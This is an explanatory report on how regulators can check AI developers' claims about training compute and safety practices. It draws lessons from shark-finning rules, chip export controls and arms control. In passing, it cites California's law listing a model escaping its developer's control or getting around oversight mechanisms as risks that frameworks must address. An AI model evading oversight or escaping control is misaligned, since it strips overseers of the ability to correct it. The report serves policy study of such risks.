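# Checking AI developers' claims about training compute and safety practices through observable proxies

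## What AI developers claim and what outsiders can see

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. A developer starts with arbitrary weights, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and has a program adjust them slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. This process is called a training run. The main run, or pre-training, can last for months. Shorter rounds usually come next, in which the model learns to follow instructions or reason through problems. The developer then releases the model to the public or uses it inside the company.

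Several governments now regulate AI developers, and they depend on what developers say about how many operations it took to train a model and how they test, monitor and secure their models. A verifier, meaning whoever checks such a claim (a regulator, an auditor, another company or another state), normally can't watch the training or the safety work, so it has to rely on the little it can see from outside.

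### What a training run leaves behind

Training an AI model takes a huge number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, focuses on this quantity.

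A modern AI chip at full speed performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need more than three thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's law begins to apply. Ten thousand such chips would need just under four months.

Developers train AI models on many chips at once. An AI chip is a processor that carries out thousands of calculations in parallel, and a data center is the building that houses these chips along with their power supply, cooling and the cabling that lets them work together on one model. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The biggest driver of recent growth has been the number of chips.

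A finished model carries no readable record of how much compute its developer used to train it or which safety practices the developer followed. The weights are only the final values from training. Counting them gives the model's size but not the amount of data the developer trained it on, and a small model can take more operations to train than a large one if its training run is long enough. Outsiders often don't even have the weights, because the developer keeps them on its own servers and lets customers exchange messages with the model.

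A model's capability is at best a rough guide to its training compute, since a strong model may come from a large training run or from more efficient methods. Erben and colleagues note that developers need steadily less compute to reach a given level of capability because data and methods improve, and further training after the main run can improve particular skills with comparatively little additional compute. They suggest using performance to flag models that look too capable for the compute their developers reported, but this check only works when developers report a figure.

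Outsiders can see a data center from the road or by satellite, and the size of the building and its power supply limits how much computing can happen inside. But they can't tell from the building how much of that computing goes into each model. The same chips can train a model one day and answer customers' questions or run hundreds of small experiments the next, and the building looks the same throughout. A developer may also rent chips in several places from cloud companies that serve many other clients.

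Developers also volunteer little information. Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies that had released reasoning models by 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. They say that much of their guidance for the EU therefore relies on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

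### Safety frameworks and system cards

Claims about safety practices reach the public mostly in documents. One such document, the safety framework, covers a company's models in general and sets out which risks the developer tests for and which safeguards it will apply. California's SB 53, available in full in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these frameworks to address "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control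 of its developer or user.

A system card is narrower and accompanies the release of a single model. It reports, among other things, how that model did in the developer's tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that details of how the developer reached those results can be scant. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the AI research nonprofit Transluce, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

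Using the model doesn't settle whether either document is accurate. If a chatbot refuses a user's request for help with a pathogen, the user learns only how it responded that time, not whether anyone tested it for biological risks before release, how long the tests took, or whether the company left an awkward result out of the system card. Customers also can't observe much of the conduct that matters. For example, the California statute calls for frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders, and the risks of models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

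### Who must tell what to whom

The EU's AI Act sorts models by size, and the lower level is the general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under the Commission's text of *Article 53*, the provider of such a model (roughly, the company that puts it on the European market) must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, with some relief for open-source releases. The provider doesn't routinely send this documentation to anyone, but hands it over at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

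The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training compute above which further duties apply. *Article 51* presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore classes it as a model with systemic risk, though the provider may try to argue otherwise. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of the moment "it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, the provider's own planners are the ones who would know this. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, since companies plan carefully before committing that much money. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model itself once it becomes aware of it, and a panel of scientific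 experts has the power to alert it.

activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now request information and access to a model, impose fines, and have a model recalled from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The same statement calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the first tool of choice, so the regulator will usually begin with the provider's own explanation.

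California's threshold is ten times the EU's. SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025), covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The statute calls such a company a frontier developer, or a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

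California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Large developers must also publish and comply with a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's transparency reports go on the developer's public website, while the corresponding EU disclosures go to regulators.

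California's statute requires transparency reports to include details such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not its training compute, the figure that brings a developer under the law. Each developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and if it concludes that it hasn't, the statute doesn't provide a calculation for anyone else to check. The legislature appears to have seen this weakness. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the law's definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027, in which the department must consider how far anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

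New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the act covers the same models as the Californian law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes an identical revenue test. Large developers answer to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and must also register, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The final text dropped the third-party audits that earlier drafts had required.

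Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the law as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and the duty of large developers to have a framework begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that large developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular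 summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, a requirement similar to California's.

The state laws and the AI Act differ a good deal in their deadlines and sanctions:

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest fine | Applies from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | activeMind.legal; European Commission |
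| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | AGORA; Inside Global Tech |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | MultiState; Morrison Foerster |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Senate GOP; Latham & Watkins |

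For a big company, the EU's maximum fine, set out in the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, is far higher than California's. A provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller one that publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

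At the federal level, the United States has only a promise from AI developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The steps are voluntary, NPR reported, and the document signalled no government regulation for now.

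In all of these arrangements, the information starts with the developer. It counts its own FLOP, writes its own framework and reports its own incidents, and it even retains the auditor in Illinois. One reason besides lobbying is that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer et al., 2026). The report describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering government bodies to verify what the companies say.

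### Understated figures and undeclared runs

A developer may declare a training run but understate the compute it used, or it may not declare the run at all. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems for the verifier.

Suppose a company tells the Commission that a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train when it really took 6 × 10^25. The verifier has a named model and a figure to check and, if the Commission follows the advice of Erben and colleagues, also the length of the run and the number and type of chips. If these are inconsistent, the verifier can ask why. Now suppose the company trains a second model on rented chips and doesn't report it. With no filing to check, the verifier first has to discover that the run took place by looking at who rents large amounts of computing, who owns the big clusters of chips, and whether any employee is willing to talk. Most such methods would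 need international coordination, and the researchers think comprehensive verification is likely to remain limited without new legal frameworks or international agreements.

A developer that understates its training compute may place a model below a legal threshold and so report nothing. If a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but its provider calculates 0.9 × 10^25, an error of a quarter, the model appears to fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the provider sees no reason to notify the Commission. Under EU law, the wrong figure should still appear in the technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. California law does not require the figure in any document.

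Two honest engineers could report different compute totals for the same training run because, according to Erben and colleagues, no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different model designs and ways of training. The EU can fine a provider for supplying incorrect information either negligently or intentionally, whereas California's ban on false statements does not cover statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

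Developers have an incentive to overstate their safety practices. A developer might state in a system card that it tested the final version of a model when it had tested an earlier one, and an auditor with access to the test records could discover the discrepancy. Undisclosed practices and incidents are harder to detect. Staff might use a powerful model internally for months without anyone assessing the risks, or a developer might never report an incident to the authorities. SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to report incidents as well as for making false statements, but the Office of Emergency Services cannot tell from the absence of a report whether an incident occurred. The statute therefore lets members of the public report incidents too, and it protects employees responsible for managing these risks who disclose a serious danger or a violation.

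## Rules that require something visible in place of something hidden

When officials cannot see the conduct they want to control, they sometimes regulate something they can see instead. Such a proxy rule has four parts. The target practice is the hidden conduct that officials want to ensure or prevent. The observable condition is the checkable fact that stands in for it, such as a weight, a document or an auditor's signature. The duty sets who must meet the condition and when, and the exceptions are the cases that the rule's own text exempts. For example, in Illinois's new AI law, the target practice is that a large developer follows its safety framework, the observable condition is a yearly review by an independent auditor, and the duty to commission the review falls on large developers.

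Fishing law has a much older example in its rules against shark finning, which regulators have rewritten several times since 1993 as crews found ways around them. NOAA Fisheries, the US federal fisheries agency, defines finning as removing a shark's fins and dumping the rest of the body at sea. Crews do it because fins are worth far more than meat. *Shark fins in Europe* (Fowler and Séret, 2010) cites late-1990s prices of $125 to $415 a kilogram for processed fins in Hong Kong and $1 to $10 for shark meat in European shops. Meat also takes up space in the hold that could carry more valuable fish. Fins take up very little, so a crew that dumps the bodies can kill many more sharks before returning to port.

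Shark finning means cutting off a shark's fins and throwing the body overboard. Removing the fins on the quay and selling the meat as well isn't finning. By the time an inspector meets the boat, any discarded bodies are at the bottom of the sea, and most vessels on the high seas carry no observer who could have seen them thrown over.

### The 5% limit and its arithmetic

The first US rule dates from 1993 and covered the Atlantic, including the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. According to NOAA's *A guide to landing shark species with fins naturally attached*, the fins that fishermen landed could weigh no more than 5% of the weight of the dressed carcasses (the bodies without heads and guts). Fishermen had to unload and weigh the fins and carcasses together. The rule targeted finning by limiting a ratio of two weights that could be observed at the dock. Regulators extended the ban on finning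 to every shark species in 1999, and in 2000 Congress extended it to all federal waters and to US vessels on the high seas.

The 5% figure came from government scientists, who weighed sharks that commercial crews had dressed at sea. Fowler and Séret report that the fins weighed 2.53% as much as the dressed carcass in silky sharks and 5.33% in sandbar sharks. Sandbar sharks dominated the catch, so regulators set the limit near the top of that range. Observers from the University of Florida later collected weights from more than 27,000 sharks of 28 species in the same fishery and found an overall ratio of 4.90%, so 5% was about right as an average.

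The legal cap on the ratio of fin weight to dressed carcass weight was much too high for species with small fins. If the cap is r and the species' true ratio is s, a carcass with a dressed weight of W allows the crew to keep r × W of fins, but one shark of that size yields only s × W. A single carcass can therefore cover the fins of r/s sharks. For silky sharks, r/s is 5/2.53, or just under 2.

Suppose a crew lands 100 silky shark carcasses of 20 kilograms each. With fins limited to 5% of carcass weight, the crew may land 100 kilograms of fins. Each shark has about half a kilogram of fins (2.53% of 20 kilograms is 0.506), so the crew can pass inspection with the fins of 197 sharks, including 97 whose carcasses it dumped at sea.

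For sandbar sharks the same division gives 0.94, so a crew that finned nothing and kept every fin would exceed the limit. In a mixed catch, unused allowance from one species makes up for the shortage in another, which helps a crew that has finned silky sharks as much as it helps honest crews with a lot of sandbar sharks aboard.

The true ratio varies even within a species, because it depends on how the crew cuts. A crude straight cut leaves a good deal of flesh on the fin, while a careful "half moon" cut leaves almost none. Some crews keep the whole tail, and others keep only its valuable lower lobe. Among 45 Spanish vessels, the fins of individual blue sharks ranged from 3% to 12% of the whole animal's weight. In *‘Fins Naturally Attached’, the globally acknowledged best practice to prevent Finning*, a paper from the advocacy group Sharkproject, Ziegler cites the staff of a Pacific tuna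 commission, who put the ratio for silky sharks at 16.05% of dressed weight. That is more than six times the US figure, and the gap presumably comes from how crews cut the fins and dress the carcass rather than from the sharks. The fishermen whom the rule is meant to restrain therefore control one of the numbers in it. A crew that trims closely lowers s, so each of its carcasses covers the fins of more sharks.

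Drying the fins lowers s, their share of the shark's weight, even further. The regional bodies that manage fishing on the high seas capped fins at 5% of the weight of sharks on board, without specifying whether the fins were wet or dry. Fowler and Séret put a blue shark's fins at 2% of the whole carcass when wet and 0.6% when dried. At 0.6%, a crew could keep the fins of eight sharks for every whole carcass on board, throwing away the other seven carcasses, and stay within the limit. Inspections were rare, so it is unknown whether any crew did this.

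Lowering the cap to 2.5% would have closed the gap for silky sharks but made most honest landings of sandbar sharks illegal. A separate cap for each species would fit better, and scientific advisers to the Atlantic tuna commission recommended ratios specific to species or fleets. But inspectors would then have to identify the species of both headless, finless trunks and heaps of loose fins.

### Why the fins must be "naturally" attached

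The 2000 Act also banned anyone from having shark fins aboard a fishing vessel without the corresponding carcass, regardless of weight (Federal Register, 2013). A later case exposed a loophole in the words "fishing vessel" that let people follow the text of the rule while defeating its purpose. *Plight of an Ocean Predator* (Baker, 2015) recounts how the US Coast Guard stopped the *King Diamond II* on its way to Guatemala with about 32 tons of fins and no carcasses. The ship's owner had changed its registration from fishing to cargo, and a foreign company had chartered it to buy fins from fishing boats on the high seas. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled for the owners of the fins because the regulations had not given fair notice that such a ship counted as a fishing vessel.

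Congress replied with the Shark Conservation Act of 2010, which changed the observable condition. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions* (2016), the regulation that carries out the Act, lists four prohibitions. Nobody may:

- remove a shark's fins at sea;
- possess a fin aboard a fishing vessel unless it is naturally attached to the corresponding carcass;
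- transfer a loose fin from one vessel to another at sea, or receive one;
- land a loose fin, or land a carcass without its fins.

The ban on transfers applies to all vessels, so it covers the cargo ship. Keeping the fins on the body also means that nobody has to calculate whether the fins match the carcasses. Each carcass accounts for the fins of exactly one shark, regardless of its species or how the crew cuts or dries the fins, and a loose fin on a fishing boat is itself a violation.

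The word "naturally" is there because a crew could otherwise fin one shark and staple or tape the fins to another carcass on the boat. NOAA Fisheries describes this as a loophole that other countries have had to deal with, including Costa Rica. Costa Rica's 2005 fisheries law required crews to land sharks with their fins attached, and officials at the national fisheries institute read this as allowing fins that the crew had cut off and tied back on. The country's Attorney General rejected that reading in July, pointing out that a crew could tie extra fins to each body or large fins to small bodies. The institute appealed twice and lost both times, and the natural attachment requirement took full effect in August 2006.

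Some fishermen argue that sharks frozen with their fins on take up too much hold space and are dangerous to handle because the fins are sharp and stick out. Costa Rican crews avoided these problems by cutting each fin most of the way through and folding it flat against the body before freezing. US law allows for the same technique, because it counts a fin as naturally attached if "some portion of uncut skin" still joins it to the carcass.

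That definition may still allow "spining", in which the crew strips the meat off a shark and leaves the fins attached to the backbone by strips of skin. Interpol warned its members about the practice in 2013. Baker describes the first prosecution, also in Costa Rica. The head of the fisheries institute had let a businesswoman's boat dock with spined sharks, reasoning that the law didn't require the body to have all its meat. A prosecutor charged them both, and in April 2014 a court ruled for the businesswoman because she had not unloaded and sold the sharks. Baker worries that a US crew could spine sharks and hand them to a foreign vessel at sea without breaking the American rule, since the fins would still be attached by skin. The example is hypothetical for US waters, but it shows that people can meet even a very good observable condition without following the practice it is meant to ensure.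 Here that is possible because lawmakers required the fins to be attached to the body but didn't specify how much of the body had to remain.

### The smooth dogfish exception

The 2010 Act has one exception, which lets fishermen cut the fins off Atlantic smooth dogfish, a small coastal shark, at sea. They must be fishing within 50 nautical miles of the Atlantic coast and hold the right state and federal permits, and smooth dogfish must make up at least a quarter of the catch they keep. Instead of leaving the fins attached, they must meet the older kind of limit, a weight ratio, under which the fins may weigh no more than 12% of the weight of the carcasses.

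NOAA Fisheries defends the exception mainly on economic grounds. Smooth dogfish meat is worth nearly as much as the fins, so a fisherman who dumped the body would give up income. The agency adds that the Atlantic population is healthy, that the species is easy to tell from other sharks that fishermen sell, and that, given the larger harvest, it made sense to let crews prepare the fish for sale at sea.

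Critics object to the 12% cap. The only measurements available when Congress acted came from six fish and gave a fin-to-carcass ratio of 3.71%. If that ratio were right, the cap would let one carcass cover the fins of more than three sharks. A later study by the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission weighed 77 fish and got 7.76% for the front dorsal and pectoral fins alone, and 13.94% with the tail included. By those figures, 12% is slightly strict for a crew that keeps the tails, but it lets a crew that discards them cover about three sets of fins with every two carcasses. The study began two years after the Act, and Baker notes that 52 of its 77 fish came from a sample of fish smaller than those fishermen usually sell. She also found nothing in the congressional record to explain the exception, which the Senate had added to the House's bill. Her best guess is that it preserved an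 existing practice in North Carolina, where the rules already exempted smooth dogfish.

The more serious objection is that crews could land other sharks as dogfish. Baker argues that a crew could cut valuable fins from a protected species and pass them off as dogfish fins, and that the trunks of blacknose and sharpnose sharks would pass for dogfish once the heads and fins were gone. NOAA's point about prices doesn't answer this, because it only explains why nobody would waste a dogfish. Its point about identification is persuasive for a whole fish, but much less so for a trunk and a box of fins. *In Troubled Waters* (2025), a study that used DNA to identify fins on sale in Singapore, reports that processing and drying remove the features that distinguish species, often making it impossible to identify a fin by eye. Still, Baker found no evidence that dogfish crews were passing off other sharks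 as dogfish.

Fishermen in California soon told the National Marine Fisheries Service that they had to cut the fins off large mako and thresher sharks to free them from the nets, and some asked for an exception with a percentage limit like the one for dogfish. The Service said it recognised the nature of their fishery but could not help, because Congress had exempted only smooth dogfish. It gave much the same answer to the many people who wanted the dogfish exception removed.

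### Europe's special permits

The EU's 2003 regulation banned the removal of shark fins at sea, but it let national governments issue special fishing permits to vessels that could justify processing fins and bodies separately on board. Early drafts limited the fins on these vessels to 5% of the sharks' dressed carcass weight, as in the United States. The final text used live weight instead, to accommodate crews that kept the whole tail and left flesh on the fins. Fowler and Séret put the new limit at roughly 11% to 15% of dressed weight.

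The permits also, in effect, replaced an observable condition with one that inspectors could not check. Nobody can weigh a live shark at the dock, so the only record of the live weight was the vessel's logbook. Permit holders could even land their fins in one port and the carcasses in another.

Spain issued 182 permits to longline vessels in 2003 and 198 in 2004, without reporting why. From 2003 to 2005, vessels with permits took an average of 87% of the Spanish fleet's shark catch. Fowler and Séret conclude that the exception had become the norm in Spain and Portugal, the EU's two main shark-fishing countries. France issued no permits, because its industry asked for a strict ban. This weakens the case that the permits met a general technical need, although French boats mostly caught different species by different methods.

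The European Commission reviewed the regulation in 2005 and saw no need to change it. In 2013, the EU abolished the permits through Regulation 605/2013 and required fins to stay naturally attached to the shark, without exceptions. By then, Ziegler writes, the EU had noted widespread failures to comply with the permits' reporting requirements.

The Marine Stewardship Council, which runs one of the leading ecolabels for seafood, made a similar decision. Under the version of its standard that took effect on 1 May 2023, a fishery must show that it has a policy of natural attachment, with no exceptions, before it can carry the label. Fins tied to the carcass with rope or wire, or bagged with it, don't count. The regional body for tuna in the western and central Pacific still accepts bags, ropes and numbered tags as alternatives. All three bring back the problem of matching fins to bodies.

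A crew can follow these finning rules by landing every shark whole and still catch too many. In *Global trade responses to shark finning regulations*, Burns, Orofino and colleagues (2026) used trade data for 188 countries from 2007 to 2020 to compare countries before and after they adopted finning rules with countries that had not adopted any. They found no statistically significant effect on exports, imports or domestic consumption of shark products, even when they looked only at countries that required natural attachment. Trade volumes don't show whether finning itself declined. But global shark deaths have continued to rise, so lawmakers who adopted these rules to conserve sharks may have got crews to land sharks whole without conserving them.

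### Rules that resemble proxy rules

Regulators also use checkable facts in other ways, which are easy to confuse with proxy rules because the same number or document can appear in both.

Regulators don't need a proxy when they can measure a practice directly, as when an observer on deck sees a crew throw a finned shark overboard. In one Pacific tuna fishery with close to full observer coverage, part of which carried the Marine Stewardship Council's label, Ziegler reports 429 incidents of finning, involving 2,152 animals, between 2012 and 2015. Most regional fishing bodies require only 5% observer coverage, so for the remaining trips they depend on what an inspector can check in port. In AI regulation, the European Commission would be measuring directly if it demanded access to a model and tested whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

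A disclosure duty requires someone to report a fact but doesn't restrict the conduct being reported. If fishermen only had to declare how many sharks they finned, a crew could fin every shark it caught and comply by reporting the number. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to state a new model's intended uses in a transparency report but doesn't restrict them. A disclosure can still become the observable condition of a proxy rule, as when officials accept a published safety framework as a sign that the developer follows it. How far they can rely on that sign depends on its error rates and on whether it deters anyone.

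Some thresholds only decide who has duties. A crew that exceeded the 5% limit in 1993 had broken the rule, but passing California's compute threshold is neither a violation nor evidence of misconduct. It makes a company a frontier developer, which must publish reports. The law uses the number of operations as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, which is hard to observe, to pick out the companies that need watching. A badly chosen threshold would impose duties on some harmless companies and miss some dangerous ones.

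A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from a stated fact unless the regulated party disproves it. US shark law still uses the 5% ratio this way. If the fins from a vessel weigh more than 5% of the carcasses after landing, the law presumes that the crew took, held or landed them illegally. Baker thinks this guards against a crew that hides loose fins aboard, arrives with the rest of its sharks intact, and mixes all the fins together when it cuts up the sharks at the dock. A crew with a hold full of sandbar sharks might exceed 5% legally, and it has the chance to prove that. The EU's AI Act likewise presumes that models above its compute threshold have high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

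## When an observable condition can be trusted

A proxy rule works only if its observable condition remains a reliable sign of the practice it stands for, even when people have a reason to produce one without the other. Before adopting a rule, a regulator can ask how much it would cost to fake the condition, how often a check would give the wrong answer, and whether the penalty would outweigh the gain from cheating. Governments have faced these questions before, in arms control and in export rules for computer chips.

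### Decoupling

Decoupling means meeting the observable condition without the target practice that it is supposed to indicate. Let G be what someone gains by evading the target practice, and C the extra cost of doing so while still meeting the condition. The condition is reliable only if

C > G

Under the 5% limit on shark fins, C was close to zero because trimming the fins closely cost a crew almost nothing. Requiring fins to stay naturally attached to the body raised C because the crew had to use hold space for a body with every set of fins.

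US export controls on AI chips failed this test within weeks. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, restricted sales of advanced chips to China in order to limit their use for military purposes, including military AI. American officials can't watch what a Chinese company does with a chip after delivery, so they regulated the chip's specifications instead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an exporter needed a licence for a chip that met both of these conditions:

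- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more;
- it had a processing score of at least 4,800.

The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. For both conditions, the Bureau used the highest values the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to test the chip.

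The transfer rate was reasonable to regulate, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly when they train one model. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could escape it by lowering either one. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported a month later that the American chip designer Nvidia was selling a new chip in China, the A800. The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the restricted A100, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Nvidia then roughly halved the transfer rate of its newer H100 to make the H800, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used (Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*).

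Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control", and it was right. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the redesign as legal. For G, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* cites a claim that the company stood to lose $400 million in sales in one quarter. C was the cost of the redesign plus any drop in what customers would pay for a chip with a slower link, and Nvidia twice decided it was worth paying.

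The customers also lost little. In October 2023, a year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips below the old limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. That month it dropped the transfer rate as a criterion, as announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The strictest controls now applied to data-center chips that scored at least 4,800, and to those that scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density limit would capture the A800 and H800.

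The density limit was meant to stop customers from buying many small chips in place of a few large ones. Three chips that score 1,600 each have the same combined score as one that scores 4,800, but a limit on the score alone would not cover them. Under the new rule, a manufacturer would have to spread a score of 1,600 over more than 270 square millimetres (1,600 / 5.92) to avoid the strictest controls. It would need more than 500 square millimetres to also avoid a lighter tier, in which exporters to China had to notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer. Larger chips cost more to make, so the density limit raises C.

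The Bureau also exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were not "designed or marketed" for data centers. This exception spares ordinary consumer chips, but manufacturers decide how to market their chips, much as fishing crews decided how to cut fins.

### Goodhart's law

Nvidia's redesign illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value when people start using it as a target. Before the October 2022 export rule, a fast link was a fair sign that a chip was good for training, because manufacturers built fast links into training chips. The rule gave Nvidia a reason to slow the link while keeping the rest of the chip as capable as possible, so a slow link became mostly a sign that the chip was meant for China.

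A regulator has to ask whether the people it regulates could change a measure without changing what they do, and can't rely on a past correlation between the two. Training compute is fairly hard to change in this way because, although a developer can lie about the number of operations, it has to perform them to train the model.

Training compute can become a worse guide to danger even when nobody is gaming it, because developers need steadily less of it to reach a given capability. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI arms control in the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) adds that models that reason at length before answering can gain new abilities from the compute they use for that reasoning, without another training run. Daley still defends training compute as a near-term warning sign, because a big run needs a lot of chips and power and produces evidence before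 the model is finished, but he doesn't expect it to remain a good proxy permanently.

### Misses and false alarms

Even when a condition is expensive to fake, the check can pass a false declaration (a miss) or flag a true one (a false alarm).

Suppose developers file 1,000 declarations and 5% of them are false. A verifier's check flags 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
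|---|---|---|---|
| False declarations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True declarations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The check sounds accurate, but only 45 of its 140 flags are right, or about 32%. True declarations are so much more common that a tenth of them outnumber nearly all of the false ones. If b is the share of declarations that are false, d the share of false ones that the check flags, and f the share of true ones that it flags, then

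share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If only 1% of declarations were false, about 8% of the flags would be right. A flag therefore justifies an investigation but not a fine. A pass is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged declarations are false.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Running another check with the same error rates on the 140 flagged declarations would leave about 50 still flagged, of which 81% would be false. But two checks that rely on records the developer wrote would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add little.

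Goodhart's law also applies to these error rates. A verifier might measure the 90% detection rate on old declarations, made before developers knew what the check looked for. If developers then learn to evade the check and the rate drops to 50%, misses rise from 5 to 25, and only 21% of flags are correct.

Arms-control negotiators have sometimes accepted many false alarms to have very few misses. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited launchers for missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Neither country ratified it, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Satellite photographs of a missile silo can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

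The treaty therefore counted launchers by type. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, limits launchers "of the types developed and tested" for launching missiles with multiple warheads. Under an agreed statement reproduced by Law Insider, if either country had developed and tested one launcher for this purpose, every launcher of that type counted. The negotiators thus wrote a rule that could produce false alarms, because a silo holding a single-warhead missile could count as if it held a missile with several warheads.

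A miss would have required a country to put multiple warheads on missiles in a type of launcher it had never tested with them. The country would have been relying on an unproven weapon, so C was high. The false alarms were tolerable because both governments knew how the count would work when they agreed on the limits. The United States listed 550 of its 1,054 land-based launchers and 496 of its 656 submarine launchers as equipped for multiple warheads in a June 1979 declaration archived by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). The rule exempted test and training launchers, so each side also had to be able to tell those from the operational ones.

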